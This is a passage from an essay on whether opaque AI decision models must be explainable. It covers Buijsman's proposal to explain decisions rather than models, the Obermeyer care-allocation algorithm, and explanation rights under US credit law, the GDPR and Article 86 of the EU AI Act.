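When a doctor has the final say, the readable model gives better results, but the best results come from letting the opaque model decide alone. Buijsman's argument from outcomes therefore depends on having a good reason to keep a person in charge. The law may require it, or the person may know something the model doesn't, but someone who cares only about results could use this table to question the doctor's role.

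In the example, explanations also have a much larger effect than they have had in most experiments. Buijsman acknowledges this, but replies that the people in those experiments usually understood the model no better after the explanation, since they could not predict its outputs any more accurately. He concludes that the experiments tested poor explanations and are weak evidence about what real understanding would do. He may be right, and a few studies have had better results with explanations designed to make the advice easy to check. But if current methods don't produce understanding, nobody has yet shown how much understanding would help.

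His other reason is that a refused applicant who can see the reasoning can point out a flaw in it, and the organisation can then avoid repeating the mistake. Some faults are easy to diagnose without seeing the reasoning. When Tesla's software misclassified the full moon as an orange traffic light, anyone could guess that the moon's shape and colour had caused the error. Subtler faults are harder to find, and even an engineer who understands one may be able to do little except retrain the model on different data.

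Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions, nobody can object to it because of its outcomes. Grote takes a similarly practical view in *The Allure of Simplicity*, where he regards opacity in medical models as a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that they work on new patients, or harder for doctors to make good decisions with them.

### Explaining the decision instead of the model

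Buijsman proposes that decision-makers should be able to explain the final decision, even if nobody can explain the model. This is possible when the model performs a different task from the decision-maker. One system he describes suggests which tests would best reduce a doctor's uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor then diagnoses the patient from the test results, and can explain the diagnosis without mentioning the system.

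Another of his examples is a health insurer that uses a model to screen claims. If a claim scores highly enough, the company pays it automatically, and nobody needs an explanation of why it paid. An employee examines every other claim without help from the model, so anyone whose claim is rejected can get reasons from the person who rejected it.

The algorithm Obermeyer and his co-authors studied looks similar, because a high score also led to automatic approval. The table shows what happened at each level.

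| Patient's score | What happened | Who could explain why the patient got no extra care? |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3% | The system automatically identified the patient for enrolment | Nobody had to |
| Next 42% | The patient's doctor considered whether the programme would help | The doctor |
| Lowest 55% | The score did not prompt anyone to consider the patient | Possibly nobody |

The arrangement meets Buijsman's requirement for the patients in the middle, whose doctors could give reasons. It fails for the lowest-scoring group, because the opaque score was effectively the decision. An equally sick White patient might have scored high enough for a doctor to consider, but patients in the lowest group would not learn this from a doctor's explanation, because no doctor had decided their cases.

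The programme also had limited places, so giving one to a patient may leave none for the next, whereas an insurer can pay one person's claim without rejecting another's. The patient who misses out has a reason to ask why the other patient got in, and the answer is that the score decided it.

So for Buijsman's proposal to work, "the decision" must include the choice of whose case a person will look at. The health system could have met the requirement by having doctors consider every patient, which would have taken a great deal of time, or by using a simple rule that it could state and defend to choose whom to refer. Someone would still have had to check whether the rule was fair, because a published rule based on past costs would have been easy to explain but would have favoured White patients in the same way.

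### People also give unreliable reasons

A common reply to demands for explanation is that people are black boxes too. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and co-authors, who observe that people are often mistaken about their motives and invent reasons afterwards. London makes the same point about doctors, whose judgements often rest on associations they can't put into words. If we accept decisions from people who can't accurately explain themselves, it seems unfair to demand more of a model.

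Some evidence suggests that people leave things out when they give reasons for their decisions. Much of the predictive power of the algorithm that predicted judges' jail decisions came from defendants' photographs, though a judge would be unlikely to cite a defendant's face as a reason. This doesn't prove that appearance influenced the judges, but reading their stated reasons wouldn't settle whether it did.

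The reply conflates two things people want from reasons. Hatherley and his co-authors distinguish an explanation of how someone reached a judgement from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. A manager may sincerely say that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience when she was really put off by his accent. Her reason is false as an explanation, but the applicant can still check it as a justification. He can show that he has the experience, or that she hired someone with less.

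Buijsman defends human explanations on similar grounds. They may be imperfect, but other people can judge them when deciding whether to agree. An appeal court, for instance, can examine whether the facts and the law support a ruling without knowing what went through the judge's mind. Buijsman also thinks the practice of giving reasons probably arose because it improves important decisions.

An organisation can offer this kind of justification for a decision made with an opaque model, as long as someone there is willing to defend the decision on grounds others can check. The comparison with people removes, at most, the demand for a complete account of the inner process, which neither doctors nor large models can give. It doesn't excuse anyone from justifying a decision, since we expect that of people too.

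The comparison also raises the standard for people. *Explanation and agency* (2022) defends a "symmetry thesis", unrelated to Hempel's. It holds that people have a general moral right to an explanation of choices that significantly affect them and that they don't understand, whether a person or a machine makes them. It finds no special reason for such a right when a machine decides. On this view, a landlord who turns a tenant away without explaining why has done something wrong, whether he used software or his own judgement.

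Justifications don't reveal hidden discrimination, however, because a biased manager can usually find a respectable reason for a decision. Detecting it requires comparing how the manager treats similar applicants. This is easier with a model, which can process the same application thousands of times with one detail changed, whereas a manager would soon notice the repetition. It would be odd to check models this way but take people's word for their own motives.

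### What the law requires

Lenders in the United States have had a legal duty to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which puts it into effect, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her only that she fell short of the required score isn't enough. The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to be factors the lender considered, but doesn't require the lender to explain how or why they counted against her.

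Maya, the invented applicant whose bank gave extra points for a landline, would therefore have a right to know that not having one was a principal reason for the refusal. The bank would not have to tell her how many points she lost, or whether having a landline makes anyone more likely to repay.

In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in guidance that lenders could not avoid this duty by using models too complex to explain. In 2025 it withdrew dozens of guidance documents on various subjects. Withdrawing guidance does not change the basic duty, which comes from the Act and Regulation B, and neither makes an exception for complex models.

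The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Explanation and the right to explanation* notes that legal scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that it does. The case involved a mobile phone company in Austria that had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's finances too weak.

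The court held that such a customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get from their data to the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far a change in the data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

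Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with a model's help. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to make a decision that significantly affects someone. If that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is close to Buijsman's proposal, since the organisation must explain the decision but isn't expressly required to explain how the model works internally. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

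Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, a new law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Article 86 is in a later chapter than those duties, in a section on remedies, so on a literal reading the postponement doesn't delay it. But the right applies only if a system counts as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the same chapter as the postponed duties, so an organisation could argue that nobody can use the right yet.

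Even if the right already applies, it may be hard to use. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them is also in the chapter on high-risk systems. Until that duty takes effect, a rejected job applicant may not know there was a system to ask about.
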